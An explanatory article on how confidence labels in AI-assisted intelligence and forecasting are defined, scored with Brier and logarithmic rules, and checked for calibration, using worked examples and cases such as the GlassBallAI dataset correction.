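# Confidence levels on AI-assisted analysis: how they are stated and scored, and whether readers should trust them

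## Likelihood, confidence and calibration

A confidence level is a label showing how sure readers should be of a judgement. Intelligence agencies have used these labels in their reports, on and off, since the 1950s. AI systems now write analytic judgements too, and some add their own confidence levels. AI-assisted analysis is analysis in which an AI system produced some or all of the judgements, whether or not a person edited them.

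Suppose a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads a month of diplomatic reporting and writes, "The ceasefire will probably hold until March." The label "Confidence: 80%" appears beside the sentence.

A reader can take that label in two ways. It may give the chance that the ceasefire will hold, in which case about four out of five such ceasefires would last. Or it may rate the evidence behind the judgement, meaning that the sources were numerous, recent and in agreement. High probability and strong evidence often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair has excellent evidence that the probability of heads is only 50%. A single unverified report from a front-line commander is weak evidence, but it may still make a ceasefire look likely to last.

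A stated probability is a number, or a word standing for a range of numbers, that expresses how likely a judgement is to be true. Analytic confidence is a rating, usually low, moderate or high, of how sound the evidence and reasoning are, and it is not a probability. The term "confidence label" covers both, as well as any score that a model prints.

Everyday English blurs the difference between confidence and likelihood. *Looking at the Fine Print*, a Saylor Academy teaching text on intelligence estimates, gives the example of a fan who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl, meaning that New England will probably win. The phrase doesn't mean that in an intelligence estimate, which uses separate terms for likelihood.

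### The American and British standards

In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the rules. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Later amendments cover annual training and an ombuds who hears analysts' complaints. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), shows no replacement.

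Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how likely an event is and how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgement. They must express likelihood using fixed terms, each with a percentage range. Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts may not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

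The directive does not define the confidence levels. American estimates use three, low, moderate and high, but the directive mentions only "high confidence", and only as an example. The scale comes from the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, according to a National Intelligence University review that ODNI (2024) released under freedom-of-information law. The review, whose information ends in April 2019, found that most agencies had agreed on the three names but not on the criteria. All of them put the quality of sourcing first. Some also considered the analyst's assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. "Moderate confidence" may therefore mean different things at different agencies.

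The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out two frameworks from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office responsible for analysts' standards. One of them, the Probability Yardstick, covers likelihood. Under the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who use a probability word that isn't in the Yardstick should explain what they mean by it.

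| Directive 203 (US) | Range | Probability Yardstick (UK) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
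| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The American and British scales look alike but are not interchangeable. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American ranges meet at their edges, while the British ones have gaps between them, so only the American scale has a term for an even chance. A language model that has learned from both kinds of document may use "unlikely" for either range, so readers need to know which scale it is using.

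The second British framework, the Analytical Confidence Rating, has the levels High, Moderate and Low. Analysts choose a rating by assessing the information base, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. An accompanying statement gives the source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, what would raise the confidence. The rating can also show how readily a judgement might change, which is perhaps the clearest reason to have a second label. If two judgements are both put at 60%, new information may overturn one that rests on a single cable but will hardly affect one that rests on a long record.

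Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, however. The National Intelligence University review calls them "separate but not separable" and illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst can sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. Writing with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. The review also objects that the same factors affect both measures, which leaves analysts and readers unsure what a confidence level conveys. This is a fair criticism of the labels as agencies have used them, but the distinction still holds, because strong evidence can support a middling probability, as it does for a fair coin.

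Both texts address human analysts, and neither mentions AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) recommended that PHIA write guidance on conveying uncertainty when intelligence comes partly or wholly from AI.

### The GlassBallAI correction

Machine output makes the confusion more likely, because a field called "confidence" can hold whatever the prompt writer requested. GlassBallAI is a public dataset of stock-market forecasts by Google's Gemini models. A developer who posts as louidev began collecting it in February 2026. Each day a model forecasts the direction of share prices over the next ten trading days, writes its reasoning and fills in a confidence value between 0 and 1. The dataset stores all this before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can adjust a forecast afterwards.

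In *GlassBallAI*, on the forum of the AI platform Hugging Face, louidev (2026) reported first results that looked alarming. Only about 28% of the forecasts in the highest confidence band had the direction right. Across all bands, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of about 22 percentage points.

Another forum member then read the prompts and found that they gave the model a scale running roughly from "speculative" to "fact-based". The model had therefore graded its evidence, not estimated the chance that the price would move as forecast. louidev accepted this and on 25 July 2026 added a correction at the top of the thread, explaining that the field measured evidential certainty and that scoring it as a probability had been imprecise. Version 2.6 of the system keeps the old field and adds "probability_of_correctness", with an instruction to estimate that probability. louidev has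 since set the rules for testing the new field on forecasts made from 14 September 2026 onwards.

The 28% figure is also doubtful for a separate reason. louidev had mislabelled the band, which ran from 0.9 to 1.0 and held only 114 forecasts, and the other member got about 44% when recomputing the figure from public price data. Either result would be very poor if the score meant a 90% chance of being right. If the score graded the evidence, a high value beside a wrong forecast would be less surprising, because heavy news coverage of a company does not make its share price predictable. But a reader who saw "confidence: 0.9" beside a forecast could not tell whether it was a probability or a grade for the evidence.

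When a model is asked how sure it is, its rating may reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and later had them either submit each answer to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted which answers a model would submit substantially better than they predicted which answers were correct. Readiness to commit is therefore a third possible meaning of a machine's "confidence", and neither government standard covers it.

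### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Once a label is clearly a stated probability, it can be checked against a good number of settled questions, meaning questions whose answers are now known. A single outcome proves little. If the ceasefire collapses in February, the 80% may still have been right, because one in five such ceasefires should collapse.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the judgements prove true. If a system attaches 80% to a hundred judgements and about eighty prove true, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration describes a set of judgements, not a single one. It also differs from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that always states 70% and is correct 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell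 in advance which of its answers are wrong.

That model lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to judgements that prove true than to those that prove false. If five of ten ceasefires hold, a system that gives each one a 50% chance of holding is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose where to send monitors. A second system gives 60% to the five that hold and 40% to the five that fail. Its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor, because all the ceasefires at 60% held and none at 40% did. A reader who knew how the second system's probabilities relate to outcomes would much prefer it to the first.

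GlassBallAI's confidence field showed weak discrimination, meaning it barely separated right forecasts from wrong ones. Before the correction, the forum member tested it on about 27,500 forecasts from all the models. In a random pair of one right and one wrong forecast, the right one had the higher confidence about 51% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. The test depends only on the order of the values, so this is a poor result whether the field is read as a probability or as an evidence grade.

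A system is overconfident when its stated probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify. For example, nineteen of twenty judgements at 95% should prove true, but an overconfident system might get only fourteen right. A system is also overconfident if events it puts at 5% happen much more often than that. The second ceasefire system is underconfident, because its probabilities stay near the middle of the scale when its knowledge would support more extreme ones.

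### Trusted and trustworthy

A judgement is trusted when readers believe it and act on it. It is trustworthy when it deserves that trust, which depends on how often judgements of its kind prove true and whether the labels on them match that rate. Adding a label does not change a judgement's accuracy.

A confidence label can therefore raise a reader's trust without being accurate. Suppose that only 60% of the judgements a system labels 95% prove true. An official who would have telephoned an embassy to check an unlabelled judgement sees the 95% and skips the call. This is false assurance, trust that a confidence label raises beyond what the accuracy supports. A label can also do good by lowering trust, if an accurate 55% prompts the official to make the call. Because more trust is not in itself an improvement, the useful measure is reliance, how far a reader acts on a machine's judgement.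 Reliance is appropriate when it is high for right judgements and low for wrong ones.

Drawing on earlier experiments, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check correct ones that sound hesitant. Automated systems can make similar mistakes. Some systems for cyber threat intelligence, the study of hackers and their methods, use a model's confidence to decide which of its findings to keep. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) warns that without calibration, such a system cannot determine whether a high confidence value is justified, and may discard sound findings because the model was underconfident.

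### The case for publishing levels, and the worry

Publishing a confidence level helps readers decide how much to rely on a judgement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that if two models are each right 90% of the time, but only one is less confident in the answers it gets wrong, that one is more useful. Writing "80% by 1 March" instead of "the ceasefire might hold" also lets anyone score the forecast later, and Directive 203 asks for judgements clear enough to be assessed for accuracy in this way. Elie Habib, the founder of World Monitor, which sells AI forecasts of geopolitical events, makes the same argument in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (2026). Habib calls a "78% probability" from a black box "decoration", but says readers can use the same number when it comes from a system with an open record. In July 2026 the company published its own scores for 32 forecasts, including the unflattering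 ones.

A number can look like a measurement even when nobody has measured anything. British intelligence analysts use words instead because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would seem too precise. Critics cited in the National Intelligence University review make the same criticism of confidence levels stated in words, so verbal labels do not fully solve the problem. For AI systems, the record that would justify a number is often missing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' technical reports for nine recent model families and found calibration results in none. A published record can also be wrong. On 7 October 2026 Habib added a notice that an audit had found that World Monitor's scorer had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decide them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a later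 probability than the one first published. Habib conceded in the notice that the July figures "are not reliable". The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but for more than two months its readers had a scorecard that looked like proof. Whether published confidence levels do more good than harm is an empirical question. It depends on how closely AI systems' stated probabilities match what happens, and on whether readers rely on them more when they are reliable and less when they are not.

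## How a stated probability is scored

A scoring rule scores each probability a system states by comparing it with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judgement proved true and 0 if it did not. The system's overall score is the average of these scores over many settled questions.

The obvious method, counting how often the forecaster was right, can mislead when the event is rare. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of a long run of American "tornado" or "no tornado" forecasts had been correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Because tornadoes are rare, anyone who wrote "no tornado" every day would also have been right nearly every time.

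To see what a better rule has to do, suppose that three AI systems judge the same 100 statements, of which 60 prove true.

| System | Stated probability | Judgements | Proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| B | 30% | 50 | 15 |
| C | 99% | 50 | 45 |
| C | 10% | 50 | 15 |

System A assigns a probability of 60% to every statement. System B divides the statements into a strong half and a weak half, and the probability it gives each half matches the share of statements in that half that turn out to be true. System C divides the statements the same way as B but assigns more extreme probabilities.

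### Why counting right answers invites bluffing

Counting right answers means treating any probability above 50% as a prediction that the statement is true, and any below 50% as a prediction that it is false. A then gets 60 right, while B and C get 80 each. The count does not distinguish B from C, although three in ten of the statements that C marked 10% came true. As Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) point out in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, such a count depends only on which side of 50% each probability falls.

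A forecaster who thinks a statement is 60% likely therefore neither gains nor loses under the count by stating 99%. But people tend to act on answers that sound confident, so a developer who wants customers has a reason to raise the confidence labels and no scoring penalty to deter it.

An intuitive fix, scoring each judgement by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, makes matters worse. Under this rule, stating 90% for a true statement gives a penalty of 0.1. Mitchell and Ferro show in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that the rule rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% has an expected penalty of 0.48 for stating 60%, but 0.40 for stating 100%. The best policy is always to state 0% or 100%. Of the three systems, the overconfident C ranks first under this rule, with an average difference of 0.22 against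 0.30 for B.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a rule that forecasters could not play. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing systems tempted forecasters into "hedging", because working out what would score well was often easier than working out the weather. The remedy was to square the distance. If p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0), the Brier score of one judgement is:

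(p − y)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Always saying 50% earns 0.25.

To see why squaring works, let q be the forecaster's true belief. With probability q the statement proves true and costs (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it proves false and costs p². The expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), depends only on the forecaster's belief, so stating a different probability doesn't change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Exaggerating worsens the expected score by the square of the exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.39 for stating 99%.

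Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if stating the true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. Counting right answers is proper but not strictly proper, because other answers can match the honest answer's expected score but not exceed it (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome is not proper. A proper rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they are trying to score well, and whether this applies to a language model depends on how developers train it.

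The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The penalty is −ln p if the statement proves true and −ln(1 − p) if it proves false, where ln is the natural logarithm. The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to p is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)], which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at p = q.

| System | Right answers | Average distance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
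|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| B | 80 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| C | 80 | 0.22 | 0.174 | 0.62 |

B's Brier score is the average squared error of its 100 judgements. At 90%, the 45 true statements contribute 0.01 each and the 5 false ones 0.81 each. At 30%, the 15 true statements contribute 0.49 each and the 35 false ones 0.09 each. The total is 15, so the score is 0.15.

Both proper rules put B first and A last, but their penalties for false statements made with near-certainty are very different. At 99%, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 100%, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite. If System C had stated 99.9% instead of 99%, its Brier score would be 0.175, hardly changed and still comfortably better than A's. Its logarithmic score would rise to 0.73, worse than A's.

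Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to fit the use. Of the two large forecasting platforms they mention, Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score better reflects the real harm where a false near-certainty could start a war. However, a single wrong "100%" permanently ruins a record under this score, which is probably too harsh for a system that rounds its numbers.

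Anyone comparing published Brier scores should check the scale. Brier's original version added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so scores ran from 0 to 2. The version now commonly used for yes-or-no questions counts only one of those errors, so its scores are exactly half as large.

### Splitting the score into three parts

A Brier score of 0.174 doesn't reveal whether a system is bad at telling judgements apart or merely bad at choosing numbers. In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the account of Finley's tornadoes, found a way to separate the two:

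Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate the parts, put all judgements with the same stated probability into one group.

- Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its judgements that proved true, averaged over all judgements.
- Discrimination, which Murphy called "resolution", is the squared gap between each group's share of true judgements and the overall share, averaged in the same way. It carries a minus sign because more of it improves the score.
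- Base-rate uncertainty is the overall share of true judgements multiplied by the share of false ones, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It belongs to the questions, and no system can alter it.

System C's calibration error is half of (0.99 − 0.90)² plus half of (0.10 − 0.30)², which comes to 0.024. Its discrimination is half of (0.90 − 0.60)² plus half of (0.30 − 0.60)², which comes to 0.09.

| System | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
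|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 less than B and C: 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.024 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.174 |

System A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. System C is miscalibrated but still scores better than A, because its labels separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones, even though the numbers are too extreme. A reader who knew C's record could treat its 99% as 90% and its 10% as 30%, and would then have the same probabilities as System B.

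Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, proves that calibration error and discrimination are each a difference between two scores. Calibration error is the score of the issued forecasts minus their score after recalibration (C minus B, 0.024). Discrimination is the score of always stating the base rate minus the recalibrated score (A minus B, 0.09). The same subtraction works for any scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, C has a calibration error of 0.15, a much heavier penalty for the same exaggeration, and discrimination of 0.21. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, had already shown that strictly proper scores in general split this way.

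Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because the base-rate part of the score depends on the questions. If 95 of 100 statements prove true, a system that always says 95% scores 0.0475. That looks far better than B's 0.15, but it takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate. Forecasters often correct for this with a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to the score for always stating the base rate. A gets 0, C about 0.27 and B 0.375. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, although for the Brier version the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

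The base rate may also be too easy a benchmark. Siegert tested forecasts of European summer temperatures against the historical average, and then against a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Against the second benchmark, the measured resolution fell by nearly half, from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. For a ceasefire, a sensible benchmark would be a forecast that whatever held last month will hold this month, which is often hard to beat.

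Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five language models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. About 40% resolved "yes", so the base-rate uncertainty is about 0.24, as in the example. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had the best Brier score, 0.227. Nel's breakdown of its answers is detailed enough to split this score into about 0.020 for calibration error, 0.034 for discrimination and 0.241 for base-rate uncertainty. The model's calibration error was slightly smaller than System C's, but it had little more than a third of C's discrimination. Its larger weakness was in separating questions that resolved "yes" from those that resolved "no", although Nel presents the results mainly as evidence of overconfidence.

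### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of judgements that were true on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point is on the diagonal. System A has one point, on the diagonal at 60%, and B has two points on it. C has one point below the diagonal, because only 90% of the judgements it put at 99% were true, and one above, because 30% of those it put at 10% were true. These two points show the usual pattern of overconfidence at both ends. Brier published an early table of the same kind for 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was 80% or more, rain fell only half the time.

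Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average size of the gap between each group's average stated probability and its observed share, weighted by group size. For C the gaps are 0.09 and 0.20, so its ECE is 0.145. A and B both score a perfect 0, because ECE does not measure discrimination. If ECE is the only score reported, a developer could rank first by giving the base rate as the probability for every judgement.

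ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the judgements. Real systems state many different probabilities, so the evaluator has to decide where to divide them. If all of System C's judgements go into a single group, the average stated probability is 54.5%, against 60% true, and the ECE drops from 0.145 to 0.055 even though no label has changed. Merging groups can never raise the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Nel's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.120 with ten groups. Merging neighbouring groups in the published breakdown gives about 0.103 with five groups and 0.078 with two.

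Very small groups distort the figure in the other direction. If B's labels differed slightly, so that each judgement fell in its own group, each observed share would be 0 or 1 and B's ECE would be about 0.30, despite its perfect calibration. An ECE therefore means very little without the number of groups and judgements.

The diagram also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted a set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal groups, and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose a method that uses the data to choose the groups. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, merges neighbours where the higher stated probability has the lower observed frequency, and repeats until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. For another set of Niamey forecasts, from a leading European weather model,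 this produced one group running from about 17% to 38%, in which rain fell 12.5% of the time, and another from about 40% to 81%, in which it fell 48% of the time. The evaluator has no settings to adjust, so two people with the same data get the same diagram.

Language models' stated confidence is also harder to score because they reuse a few numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that the open model Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values across one dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Most groups in a reliability diagram would then be nearly empty, and judgements that all have the same number show no discrimination under any scoring rule.

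A more basic error is to score the number against the wrong event. Nel's prompt asked each model for an answer, "yes" or "no", and then for its confidence that the answer was "yes". According to the published tables, GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but put the chance of "yes" below 50% only once. It was most likely reporting confidence in its own answer. A correct "no" with 95% confidence should have a squared error of 0.0025, but if the 95% is read as the chance of "yes", the error is 0.90. GPT-5.2 had the worst ECE of the five models, 0.395, and the paper's claim that extended reasoning harms calibration depends heavily on that figure. Three of the other models show a milder mismatch, while Claude Opus 4.5's numbers roughly fit its answers. Until someone rescores the data, the comparison between models is unreliable.

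### Scoring words and ranges

A word such as "likely" can be scored once it is assigned a range of probabilities. Under the American Directive 203, it means 55–80%. The simplest method is to take the midpoint, 67.5%, and calculate the Brier score as usual. But Mitchell and Ferro prove that this method is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide, and the American ones are not. For example, an analyst who believes the probability is 57% should write "likely", but would expect a better score for "roughly even chance", because its midpoint, 50%, is closer to 57%.

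Mitchell and Ferro derive a version of the Brier score that removes the temptation. For a range from a to b, the judgement costs (1 − a)(1 − b) if it proves true and ab if it proves false. "Likely" therefore costs 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09 when true and 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 when false. With a true belief of q, the expected cost is:

(q − a)(q − b) + q(1 − q)

The product (q − a)(q − b) is negative when q lies inside the range and positive when it lies outside, so the range that contains the belief always scores best. This holds even when the ranges have gaps between them, as on the British Probability Yardstick, though the Yardstick has no term for a belief of 78%, which falls in one of the gaps.

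In American terms, System A would write "likely" every time, B would write "very likely" and "unlikely", and C would write "almost certain" and "very unlikely". Their range scores are 0.23, 0.14 and 0.165, in the same order as before. These scores are slightly lower than ordinary Brier scores and are comparable only with one another.

Mitchell and Ferro tested how much harm the midpoint method does by taking real rain forecasts from the British and Australian weather services and working out what a forecaster would have published to get the best midpoint score. In most cases the forecaster would have chosen a wrong range up to about 15% of the time, yet the measured skill hardly changed. The midpoint is therefore good enough for a rough comparison of systems, but it is a poor basis for rewarding analysts or training a model, because the published confidence levels would gradually stop matching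 the actual estimates.

Phrases such as "might" or "cannot be ruled out" can't be scored this way because they have no agreed probability range. A scorer must set the range before the outcome is known, since a range chosen afterwards can make almost any judgement look sound.

### Why analytic confidence resists scoring

"Moderate confidence" does not give a probability that the judgement is true, so there is no number to subtract from the outcome. Suppose an analyst writes that a ceasefire will probably hold and gives the judgement low confidence. Whether the ceasefire holds or collapses does not show whether the low rating was right, because the evidence may have been thin in either case.

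Once an agency says what a confidence rating predicts, the rating can be tested. The simplest prediction is that high-confidence judgements should prove right more often than low-confidence ones, which anyone can check by counting. Neither government standard includes this prediction, however, because strong evidence may support only an even chance of an event happening.

A fairer test compares judgements with the same stated probability. Close to 60% of the high-confidence judgements at 60% should prove true, while the share of low-confidence ones that prove true may be further from 60%. Another test draws on the British framework, in which the confidence rating can indicate how readily a judgement might change. If it does, low-confidence probabilities should move further than high-confidence ones as new reports arrive. An agency could measure this without waiting for the outcome.

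An agency could instead define "high confidence" as being right 80% of the time. The Brier score would apply directly, but the label would then be a stated probability, and readers would lose the separate rating of the evidence.

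## What a good calibration record does and does not guarantee

A calibration record describes a batch of past judgements, but the reader needs to know about the next one, which may concern a different subject or come from a newer model. Some judgements are never shown to be right or wrong, so no record covers them.

### Calibrated overall, wrong on one subject

System B in the previous section gave 50 judgements a probability of 90%, and 45 of them proved true. Suppose that 30 of the 50 concerned elections and the other 20 concerned weapons programmes.

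| Subject | Judgements at 90% | Proved true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| Weapons programmes | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Both | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The system is underconfident about elections and overconfident about weapons, and the two faults cancel out in the total. An official who reads only the weapons judgements will find twice as many errors as the label implies. The overall Brier score barely shows the problem. If System B had given 97% on the election judgements and 80% on the weapons ones, its score on these 50 judgements would have improved only from 0.090 to 0.083.

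Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard, called multicalibration, to address hidden faults of this kind in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about fairness. For example, a bank's algorithm could give every member of a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but the bank would deny loans to members who could easily repay them.

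A system is multicalibrated for a chosen list of subgroups if it is calibrated, within a set tolerance, inside every subgroup on the list. The subgroups can overlap. For intelligence work, they might include judgements about weapons, judgements about one country and judgements that rest on a single source. The algorithm looks for a subgroup and a stated probability where the predictions miss the observed frequency by more than the tolerance, shifts those predictions towards the frequency, and repeats until no such cases remain. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this adds almost nothing to the squared error.

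Someone has to choose the list of subgroups. Nobody can demand calibration in every conceivable subgroup, because that would essentially require knowing the true probability of every event. Critics also can't pick the subgroup after the outcomes are known. System B's five false judgements are a subgroup in which it was wrong every time, but nobody could have identified them in advance. The subgroups must therefore depend only on information available when the system makes the judgement.

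The other drawback is the amount of data required. The number of settled cases sufficient for the paper's guarantee grows slowly with the number of subgroups, so going from 10 subgroups to 100 only doubles it. Halving the size of the smallest subgroup multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. These are worst-case figures and real systems may need fewer cases, but they show why a vendor with a few hundred settled forecasts can't promise calibration on a narrow subject.

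### A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing

Calibration has a stranger weakness. A forecaster can achieve it in the long run without knowing anything about the subject.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who decides each day whether it rains. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can work out each forecast in advance, send rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points.

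A little randomness is enough for the forecaster to escape. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) describes an earlier method of Foster's that chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when the forecaster said 40%, and on fewer than 50% of the days when the forecaster said 50%. Today the forecaster tosses a weighted coin to choose between the two. Rain would improve the record at 50% and worsen the record at 40%, while a dry day would do the reverse. With the right weights, the two effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains, so the errors grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts. The method uses only the past record and requires no knowledge of weather.

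*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that such a method must exist. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy for choosing the weather could be calibrated by stating the true chance of rain each day, so every strategy of Nature's has a forecasting strategy that works against it. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then implies that a single randomised strategy works against all of them. According to Hart, journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because editors thought the result could not be true.

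Hart also shows that the forecaster needs N³ forecasts to get the expected average gap between stated probability and observed frequency down to at most 1/N. That means 1,000 forecasts for a gap of 10 percentage points and 8,000 for a gap of 5. The trick is therefore a practical worry mainly for large automated records, since a system that forecasts thousands of quickly settled questions could reach those numbers but one that makes forty judgements a year could not.

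System A in the previous section was calibrated and uninformative too, but it had to know that 60% of the statements were true. Foster and Vohra's forecaster doesn't need to know the base rate, which can change at any time. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence of expertise. Checking calibration within subgroups helps less than one might hope, because later theorists showed that a randomising forecaster can also stay calibrated on selected subsequences of the questions.

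Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. A forecaster who knows nothing can remove the calibration error from that score, but only one who has found a pattern in the events or had some luck can show discrimination. They do not dismiss calibration, which makes forecasts easier to use.

### How many settled judgements a record needs

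Most records of analytic judgements are far too short to show whether the stated confidence levels match the long-run rate of true judgements. System B's 16 true weapons judgements out of 20 suggest overconfidence, but if its 90% were correct, a result that bad or worse would still happen about 13% of the time. A result that matched the 90% would be equally weak evidence. If 18 of the 20 had proved true, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 68% to 99%.

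The standard sample-size formula for testing a proportion gives the number of settled judgements needed. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US government's measurement institute, derives it, and SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives a version for one-sided tests. Let p₀ be the stated probability and p₁ the true rate that the test should detect. The usual settings are a 5% two-sided test, which wrongly condemns an accurate label one time in twenty, and 80% power, which means the test catches the fault four times in five. The number of judgements is then:

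n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

If the stated confidence is 90% and the true accuracy is 80%, the numerator is 1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4 = 0.924. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 85.4, so the test needs 86 judgements.

| Stated probability | True rate | Settled judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 95% | 90% | 185 |
| 60% | 50% | 191 |
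| 90% | 85% | 316 |

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough near 100%, but its results are about the right size. They also fit experience with people, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that trainers often need 100 or more trials to estimate one person's miscalibration.

Each number in the table applies to a single label. An agency checking seven probability terms across ten subjects would need about 6,000 judgements, at 86 for each of the 70 combinations, whereas World Monitor's scorecard had 32 forecasts in all.

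The formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is often untrue in intelligence work. Twenty judgements about the same war may all depend on whether one army attacks. If judgements come in clusters of ten and the outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, from 86 to about 320. Share prices also tend to rise and fall together, so a large dataset of share-price forecasts may contain much less information than its size suggests.

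Large calibration errors are much easier to detect than small ones. If only 60% of the judgements labelled 95% are true, ten settled judgements will reveal the problem about four times in five. A short record can therefore be enough to expose the worst overconfidence, but not to show that a label is accurate to within a few percentage points.

### When the record no longer applies

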